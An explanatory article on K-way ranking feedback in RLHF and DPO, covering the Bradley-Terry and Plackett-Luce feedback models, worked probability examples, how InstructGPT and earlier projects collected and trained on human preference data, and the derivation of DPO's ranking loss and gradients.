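# K-way ranking feedback in RLHF and DPO, and the case for studying other kinds of human feedback

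## What is K-way ranking feedback?

K-way ranking feedback is a way of collecting human judgments for training language models. A person reads one prompt and K answers to it, usually all from a language model, and ranks the answers from best to worst. The ranking serves as training data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the example prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". In this paper, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained on human judgments. Suppose a model produces four answers to the prompt. Answer A lists five practical ideas. Answer B also lists five, but two of them are the same idea in different words. Answer C stops after three, and answer D is a short essay on burnout with no list. A labeler (a person who judges model answers for training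 or evaluation) ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. The labeler submits only this order, without saying how much better A is than B or whether A is any good.

When K = 2, the task is a pairwise comparison in which the labeler picks the better of two answers. K is rarely large because people cannot judge many choices well at once, as Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time.

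### From rankings to a trained model

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of its training data, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to address this. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which labelers write good answers to a set of prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to each of many prompts, labelers compare or rank those answers, and developers fit a reward model to the results. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that predicts how highly people would value the answer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model at this stage a policy, meaning a probability distribution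 over possible answers.

The objective in this last step is not the score alone. It also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the two diverge. The number β weights this penalty. With β = 0.1, if the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward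 model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model.

### Feedback models

Both RLHF and DPO have to turn a ranking of answers into numbers that a training algorithm can use, which requires an assumption about how people reply. A feedback model states that assumption in full. It specifies the question put to the person, the replies the person can give, and the probability of each reply given the rewards of the answers. A reward here is a hidden number that stands for an answer's quality. A feedback model is a short mathematical description of how people reply, unlike a reward model, which is a trained network.

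The probabilities are necessary because labelers do not all give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A feedback model that did not allow for disagreement could not account for the other 27% or so.

Changing any of the three parts produces a different feedback model, even if the answers on the screen stay the same. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) compares two such models, in which a person sees k items and either names only the winner or puts the top m in order. With nine answers on the screen, there are 9 possible replies if the labeler names a winner, 72 if the labeler orders the top two, and 362,880 if the labeler ranks all nine. The same rule generates the replies in each case, but the labeler reports a different amount of the order. The paper finds that top-m replies reduce the number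 of questions needed by roughly a factor of m.

### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

For pairwise comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The chance that the labeler prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance of being preferred, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler prefers the first answer.

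The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best answer out of all K, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each answer's reward. The labeler then sets that answer aside, picks the best of the remaining K − 1 by the same rule, and continues until none are left. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices gives the probability of the whole order. If τ(k) denotes the answer in position k, then

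$$P(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_{\tau(j)}}}$$

For K = 2 the product has two factors. The first is e^{r₁}/(e^{r₁} + e^{r₂}), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The second is 1, because only one answer is left to choose. So the Bradley-Terry model is the Plackett-Luce model for two answers, and a result proved for Plackett-Luce rankings also applies to pairwise comparisons. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that reward modelling and DPO both rely on the statistical assumptions of the Plackett-Luce model.

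These formulas use rewards to calculate the probability of labelers' replies. In training, the replies are known and the rewards are not, so the rewards have to be inferred. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed replies most probable. Suppose 100 labelers compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. A reward difference of 0 would make this result very unlikely, and so would a difference of 5. The result is most probable when A's reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 0.99, because the model then gives A a 0.73 chance of being preferred.

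In practice nobody asks the same question a hundred times. The reward model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so a judgment about one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers to other prompts. Training looks for the parameters that make all the labelers' replies together most probable. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each reply is the negative logarithm of its probability. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the labeler's preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

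### A worked example

Suppose three answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their weights in the Plackett-Luce formula are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11. The labeler therefore ranks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Among the remaining two answers, the labeler ranks B above C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

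| Order | Probability of the first choice | Probability of the second choice | Probability of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The correct order is the most likely one, yet it turns up a little less than half the time. One ranking is noisy evidence.

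Maximum likelihood also can't give finite reward estimates from a single ranking. Suppose the only data point is the order A, B, C. Three equal rewards give it a probability of 1/6 (0.167), rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.486, and rewards of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.763. Widening the gaps always raises the probability, so the estimated gaps grow without limit. They stay finite only if some labelers ranked the answers differently or the analyst limits the rewards in advance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) limit the rewards in their theoretical study, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They model the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and cap the overall size of the weights.

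### What a constant leaves unchanged

Add 100 to each reward in the example, so that A, B and C have 102, 101 and 100. Every weight grows by the same factor, e¹⁰⁰. That factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_1+c}}{e^{r_1+c}+e^{r_2+c}+e^{r_3+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_1}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3})}=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

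All six probabilities in the table stay the same, as they do for rewards of −3, −4 and −5. So no number of rankings can distinguish three excellent answers from three terrible ones with the same reward gaps between them. A labeler who ranks three false answers to a medical question gives the same kind of feedback as one who ranks three correct answers.

The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions give every ranking the same probability. Rankings therefore provide no evidence that an answer with a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than an answer with a reward of 1 on another.

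This does not harm policy training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy under the objective with the drift penalty, because the policy only chooses among answers to a given prompt. Researchers who want definite reward values fix the missing constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the answers written by labelers had an average score of 0. This zero point comes from the written answers, not the rankings, and one shift for the entire network cannot set a separate constant for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues instead require the weights in their reward formula to add up to zero.

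Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the rewards changes them. Doubling rewards of 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0 raises the probability of the expected order from 0.486 to 0.763. A large collection of rankings therefore carries some information about the size of the gaps, but only indirectly, through how often labelers disagree. If almost everyone puts A above B, the fitted gap is wide. This could mean that A is far better, or that A is slightly better in a way nobody misses, such as having one fewer spelling mistake. The Plackett-Luce model can't distinguish the two.

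### Breaking a ranking into pairs

A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. For example, the order A, B, C implies that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Splitting a ranking this way is called rank breaking, and it lets developers who collect rankings train with the Bradley-Terry formula alone. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT. The alternative is a listwise loss, which uses the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking.

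The table shows why rank breaking is reasonable. Three of the six orders put A above B: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Their probabilities add up to 0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066 = 0.731, which is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a reward difference of 1. Any pair taken from a Plackett-Luce ranking likewise follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under this feedback model and for the linear rewards they study, using either the split pairs or the full likelihood leads to the true rewards as the data grow.

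The pairs are not independent, but a loss that adds them up treats them as if they were. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities for the order A, B, C gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, not 0.486. Part of the difference arises because three independent comparisons can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The two possible circles have a combined probability of about 0.127, so the pairwise calculation assigns about an eighth of the probability to outcomes that a labeler who submits a ranking cannot produce.

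### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Rankings and pairwise comparisons are ordinal feedback because they show only which answer is better. Cardinal feedback, such as a score out of seven, also shows how much better it is, or how good an answer is. Ouyang and colleagues asked for such scores when they evaluated their finished models, along with yes-or-no labels for faults such as invented facts. The loss for their reward model uses only the comparisons.

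*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) models ranking and absolute feedback in the same notation. In both models, a labeler sees a list of K answers to one prompt. In the ranking model, the labeler puts the answers in order, and the probability of each order follows the Plackett-Luce formula. In the absolute model, the labeler gives every answer a number, equal to the answer's reward plus random noise that averages zero. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a labeler might report 2.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For rewards of −3, −4 and −5, the reports would scatter around those values, so the constant that drops out of every ranking is visible in the ratings. This depends on the strong assumption that labelers apply the scale without any steady bias of their own. Nagpal makes the related point that with some absolute ratings in addition to rankings, an analyst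 could estimate how the utilities themselves are distributed, and could also estimate relative utility better.

### One format among several

Ranking is one of several ways people can guide a model. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for learning a reward and sorts them by what the person supplies: demonstrations of the task, a goal to reach, or preferences between alternatives. Rankings are one type of preference feedback, along with winner-only choices and partial orders.

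Much of the theory and many of the tools nonetheless assume K-way rankings, or their two-answer case. The training loss in DPO comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a Plackett-Luce version for longer rankings. The convergence proofs of Zhu and colleagues assume that labelers rank according to Plackett-Luce. Thekumparampil and colleagues start from the same formula in their algorithm, which decides which sets of K answers to show people when the number of questions is limited. They list as a limitation that they considered only K-way questions, a format "popularized by RLHF". Mukherjee and colleagues also studied ratings, but they too note that there are many other feedback models they did not study. Their general method for choosing questions worked for both formats, but ratings and rankings each needed their own estimator and their own proof of how fast the error shrinks.

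## How did ranking several answers become a standard format?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers on the first RLHF projects asked people to make one choice at a time, usually between two options, rather than rank several answers. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers switched to rankings of several answers to collect comparisons faster, and kept a training loss designed for pairs.

### Clips, continuations and summaries

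In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true score. A contractor watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not be compared. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

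Christiano and colleagues based the training loss on the Bradley-Terry model and defined a clip's reward as the sum of the predicted rewards of its moments. They discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare and counted a tie as half a preference in each direction. Training on a tie brings the two clips' predicted rewards closer together, because the loss is 0.69 when they are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor replied at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. If the rewards differ by 5, the plain Bradley-Terry model gives a 99.3% chance that the contractor prefers the clip with the higher reward. With the allowance for random replies, that chance is 94.4%, and it cannot exceed 95% however large the difference.

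In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Labelers saw four continuations of a passage, or four summaries of a text, and picked the best one. Offering four options instead of two let labelers judge more answers for each prompt they read. The researchers had also considered numerical scores, but people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

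The loss in this project used the probability of the labeler's pick, b, among the four answers:

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

The first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula is the probability that the labeler picks a given answer as the best. If the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the labeler picks the answer with the highest reward 64% of the time. The pick shows that one answer beats the other three but leaves the order of those three unknown.

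About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, possibly because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, but with the hired labelers on only 46% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

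Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to two options. Their labelers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. To improve the data, the researchers collected it in large batches and supervised labelers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the training loss used only which summary they preferred.

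In this project labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier ones, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, agreement among researchers was about 0.47 in the earlier project and 0.46 in the later one. Agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.54. The closer supervision probably explains more of this rise than the switch to pairs, although the summaries also came from different models.

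*WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, kept the two-answer format. The released dataset contains 19,578 pairs of answers and records the strength of each preference as a number from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the reward model only on the sign, which shows which answer was preferred, and treated a score of 0 as a 50% chance that either answer was preferred.

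### How InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a labeling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, but used their judgment to make the final selection.

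The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. Customers of OpenAI's commercial language model service submitted 26,584 of them, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. For each prompt, a labeler received four to nine answers. Most answers came from models that had only supervised fine-tuning, and some from models already trained with RLHF.

On the labeling screen, the labeler first scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, invented facts, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. The yes-or-no questions changed during the project, so not every prompt has every label.

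OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and dropped the tied pairs before training. A ranking of four answers with one tied pair supplied five comparisons instead of six. Christiano and colleagues had instead used ties as evidence that two rewards were close. If labelers mostly tie the close calls, the remaining data can overstate how decisive the labelers were.

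OpenAI gave labelers written instructions on what counted as a better answer, and changed them over time. Labelers producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. An answer could still rank higher for being much more helpful if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. If two answers were similarly helpful but had different faults, labelers ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower, or marked a tie if they could not tell.

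These instructions can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer solves the user's problem but includes a false claim, and another is accurate but leaves out half the solution. A labeler could reasonably put the first answer on top during training and the second on top during evaluation. The answers and the form of the reply would be the same, but different rewards would best explain the two rankings because the labeler was answering a different question each time.

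Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several answers "to speed up comparison collection". A labeler who judged the 36 pairs among nine answers one at a time would see the prompt 36 times and 72 answers, counting repeats, but a labeler who ranks the nine can read the prompt and each answer once. Much of the saving comes from not rereading answers, since half the training prompts were no longer than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sorting uses up some of the saved time, because a long list takes more effort to put in order than a short one.

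### Training on every pair

InstructGPT's reward model learned from all the pairs in each ranking. For one prompt x with K answers, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i\succ j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in which the labeler ranked answer i above answer j, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average, so a prompt with nine answers doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all prompts.

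Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5, 1.0, −0.5 and 0. The model has C and D in the wrong order.

| Pair | Reward difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| A over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| B over D | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| C over D | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The average loss is 0.38, and the one mistaken pair accounts for more than 40% of the total. The next update will push C's score up and D's score down.

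The researchers initially shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, as if each pair came from a separate labeling task. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through this dataset, adapting to details of the training examples and predicting new comparisons less well. This happened because each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling spread those pairs across training, so the network could be updated on the same answer eight separate times. One pass through the pairs was then similar to several passes through the answers, and this reward model overfitted quickly whenever it trained for more than one pass.

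Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, so that each answer contributes to only one update per pass. In the example, the comparison with A pushes B's score down, the comparisons with C and D push it up, and the update combines these effects. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on comparisons outside the training set improved considerably. Each batch contained 64 prompts, and therefore up to 2,304 pairs.

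Grouping the pairs also saves computation. A forward pass runs the network once on a prompt and answer to produce a score. Nine forward passes give nine scores, and subtracting these from one another gives all 36 reward differences. If the pairs were spread across the dataset, the network would have to score both answers in every pair, which takes 72 passes. (Ouyang and colleagues count a pair as one pass, which gives 36.) The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to K when the pairs are grouped, and roughly with the square of K when they are spread out.

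A listwise loss offers both benefits without splitting the ranking into pairs, since it also needs only K scores and can use the whole ranking in one update. The experiment with shuffled data is evidence for processing each ranking as a unit, but it doesn't show which loss to use.

### Agreement between labelers and the reward model's accuracy

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same companies, who skipped the screening test and produced no training data. This group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The screened labelers therefore did not agree with one another more often, although the screening test also covered other things, such as sensitivity to harmful content. The researchers compare these figures with the 73% agreement on pairs of summaries in the earlier project,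 so they are evidently rates for pairs, not whole rankings.

The researchers divided the labelers into five groups to test whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular people. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the excluded group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new labelers. Because those labelers belonged to the same small workforce, however, the test gives little indication of how well the model would predict the wider public's preferences.

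Disagreement among labelers limits how far above 72% a reward model's accuracy could go. Two simple cases, both consistent with 72.6% agreement, show how much that limit can vary. In one, everybody agrees on 45% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, so no reward model could predict an individual labeler's choices with more than about 73% accuracy. In the other, every pair divides labelers 84 to 16, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If the accuracy and agreement figures describe similar pairs, InstructGPT's reward model was somewhere between almost at the limit and 11 percentage points below it. More labels per pair would narrow this range, but OpenAI usually paid for only one.

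### Did other projects adopt rankings?

InstructGPT's results gave other developers a good reason to copy its methods. Labelers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This result reflects the whole training procedure, including the written demonstrations and the reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much the rankings contributed.

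In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) cite the InstructGPT procedure and describe its reward model as trained on human rankings. With more than 13,500 volunteers, they built a public dataset for the same kind of training. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, arranged in branching conversations where one prompt can have several replies. Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message and rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. People wrote most of the replies, since only 8,576 of the messages are synthetic.

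Several volunteers could rank the same replies, so Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure. The standard method compares every pair of replies and counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts the majority preferences from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose four volunteers rank three replies A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Seven of the nine prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. The first two majorities put A above B and B above C, so A must also be above C. The third majority contradicts this, so the method skips it and the merged order is A, B, C.

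Only four of the nine volunteers submitted that order, but the merged ranking would be the same if all nine had. Merging removes much of the disagreement that a Plackett-Luce model uses to estimate reward gaps, so fitting the model to the merged order as if it were one person's ranking would tend to overestimate the gaps.

Language models now also do some K-way ranking in place of human labelers. *Are You Sure?* (2024), which proposes repeated ranking as a way to build better preference datasets, includes a prompt for an AI judge to rank a whole set of answers. The judge briefly explains each answer's merits and drawbacks, then lists the answers in order, with an equals sign for ties.

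Other AI judges compare two answers. In one prompt from *Libra* (2025), the judge writes its own answer, then decides whether one of two other answers is slightly or significantly better. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a judge gives a short justification and names the better of two answers. Both papers call this task "pairwise ranking", so "ranking" in a paper can mean comparing only two answers.

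Researchers still collect pairwise comparisons too. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same format as the 2017 experiments. A person watches two clips in which an agent has the same starting point, goal and obstacles, then chooses the better clip. The person also records reasons for the choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the preference and the reasons. The Bradley-Terry model still gives the probability of the preference.

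K-way ranking is therefore common, but it has not replaced pairwise comparison. Examples since 2024, which come from research on reward models and preference data, show that both formats remain in use and that AI judges work with both. They are weaker evidence about what the largest developers collect for their released models, or how much of that work they give to AI judges.

### Collecting rankings and training on rankings

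People are confused about what is standard partly because they treat data collection and training as the same choice. In several of these projects, labelers reported more information than the training loss used.

| Project | What the labeler saw | What the labeler reported | What the reward model's loss used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2 clips | A preference, a tie or "cannot compare" | The preference or tie |
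| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 texts | The best one | The best one out of 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 summaries | A preference with a level of confidence | The direction of the preference |
| *WebGPT* | 2 answers | A preference with a strength | The direction, or a 50% label for a tie |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9 answers | A ranking with ties, scores and yes-or-no labels | The untied pairs |

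Among these projects, only Ziegler and colleagues trained on a choice among more than two answers, and their labelers did not rank the answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, but its reward model learned from pairs, so InstructGPT is a precedent for collecting K-way rankings but not for using a listwise loss.

A developer who keeps the original rankings can train on the pairs, the winners or the complete orders, and can change the loss later without asking labelers again. If labelers pick only the winner, the order of the other answers cannot be recovered. This is a practical reason to collect rankings even when the first model will train on pairs. It does not show that rankings are the best use of a labeler's time, and InstructGPT's developers suggested that labelers might provide a more efficient signal by editing answers or writing critiques of them.

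## How does DPO learn from a ranking?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy itself as the reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting model is. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from the RLHF objective, and the derivation works for rankings as well as pairs.

### The best policy for a given reward

The RLHF objective adds up the average reward and the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is also an average over the policy's own answers, so both parts fit into one average:

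$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^{r/β}, the two terms combine:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy would then equal the denominator. But the denominator's values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so we divide them by their total, Z(x):

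$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so dividing by it changes the objective only by a constant and leaves the best policy the same.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^{r} gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, so Z(x) is 2.79 and the best policy gives the answers with probabilities 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. A smaller β allows more drift from the starting model, and at β = 0.5, A's probability would be 0.80.

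Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real language model, because the sum has a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. The probability of one answer is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

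$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03, and β log Z(x) is 1.03. Adding 1.03 to each recovers the rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

A developer can therefore search over policies instead of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this search still covers every pattern of preferences a Plackett-Luce model can describe, provided the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Each set of equivalent reward functions (those that differ only by a constant for each prompt) contains exactly one that equals an implicit reward with no constant added.

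### Why Z(x) cancels

The next step is to put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line. Raising e to the power of β log Z(x) gives Z(x)^β, and this factor appears in every term. If uᵢ stands for the ratio π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x) raised to the power β, then

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{Z(x)^{\beta}u_1}{Z(x)^{\beta}u_1+Z(x)^{\beta}u_2}=\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

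The factor also cancels at each stage of the Plackett-Luce formula, because all the remaining answers belong to the same prompt and so share it.

The cancellation requires a feedback model whose reply probabilities depend only on the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. The exponential form of these models is not necessary. Picking a single winner under the Plackett-Luce rule meets the requirement, as does the Bradley-Terry model with an allowance for random replies, which Christiano and colleagues used. A rule that labelers mark a tie whenever two rewards are within half a point of each other would also meet it. Comparing answers to different prompts does not, because the prompts have different values of Z(x). Scoring a single answer also fails, because there is no second answer to cancel the Z(x) term.

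### The loss for a full ranking

To train on rankings, DPO replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, π_θ, and minimizes the negative logarithm of each ranking's probability. If the answers are numbered from best to worst, the loss for one ranking is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}$$

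For K = 2, the ranking loss is the usual DPO loss on a pair. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking loss as a series of K − 1 classification problems. In each one, the policy has to identify the best remaining answer.

If the implicit rewards are 2, 1 and 0 in the labeler's order, the first choice adds 0.408 to the listwise loss and the second adds 0.313, for a total of 0.721. Splitting the ranking into its three pairs and averaging their losses gives 0.251. The pairwise figure is lower because it averages three comparisons while the listwise figure sums two choices, not because the policy fits the pairs better. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero. Any ranking of three answers then has a listwise loss of log 6, or 1.792, and an average pairwise loss of log 2, or 0.693.

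### What the two losses push up and down

The gradient of a loss shows how training will change the policy. For a pair with preferred answer w and other answer l, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(s_l-s_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the other's down by the same amount. The factor σ(s_l − s_w) is the probability of the wrong preference under the implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 when the preferred answer leads by 1, and 0.73 when it trails by 1, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

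The gradient of the ranking loss follows from the formula above:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)-\sum_{j=k}^{K}p_{kj}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big]$$

Here p_kj is the probability of picking answer j at choice k under the implicit rewards. Each choice pushes up the best remaining answer and pushes down each of the others in proportion to its probability of being picked. The table shows the pushes for implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, before multiplying by β.

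| Answer | Push from the first choice | Push from the second choice | Total push, listwise loss | Push, average of three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.335 | none | +0.335 | +0.129 |
| B | −0.245 | +0.269 | +0.024 | 0 |
| C | −0.090 | −0.269 | −0.359 | −0.129 |

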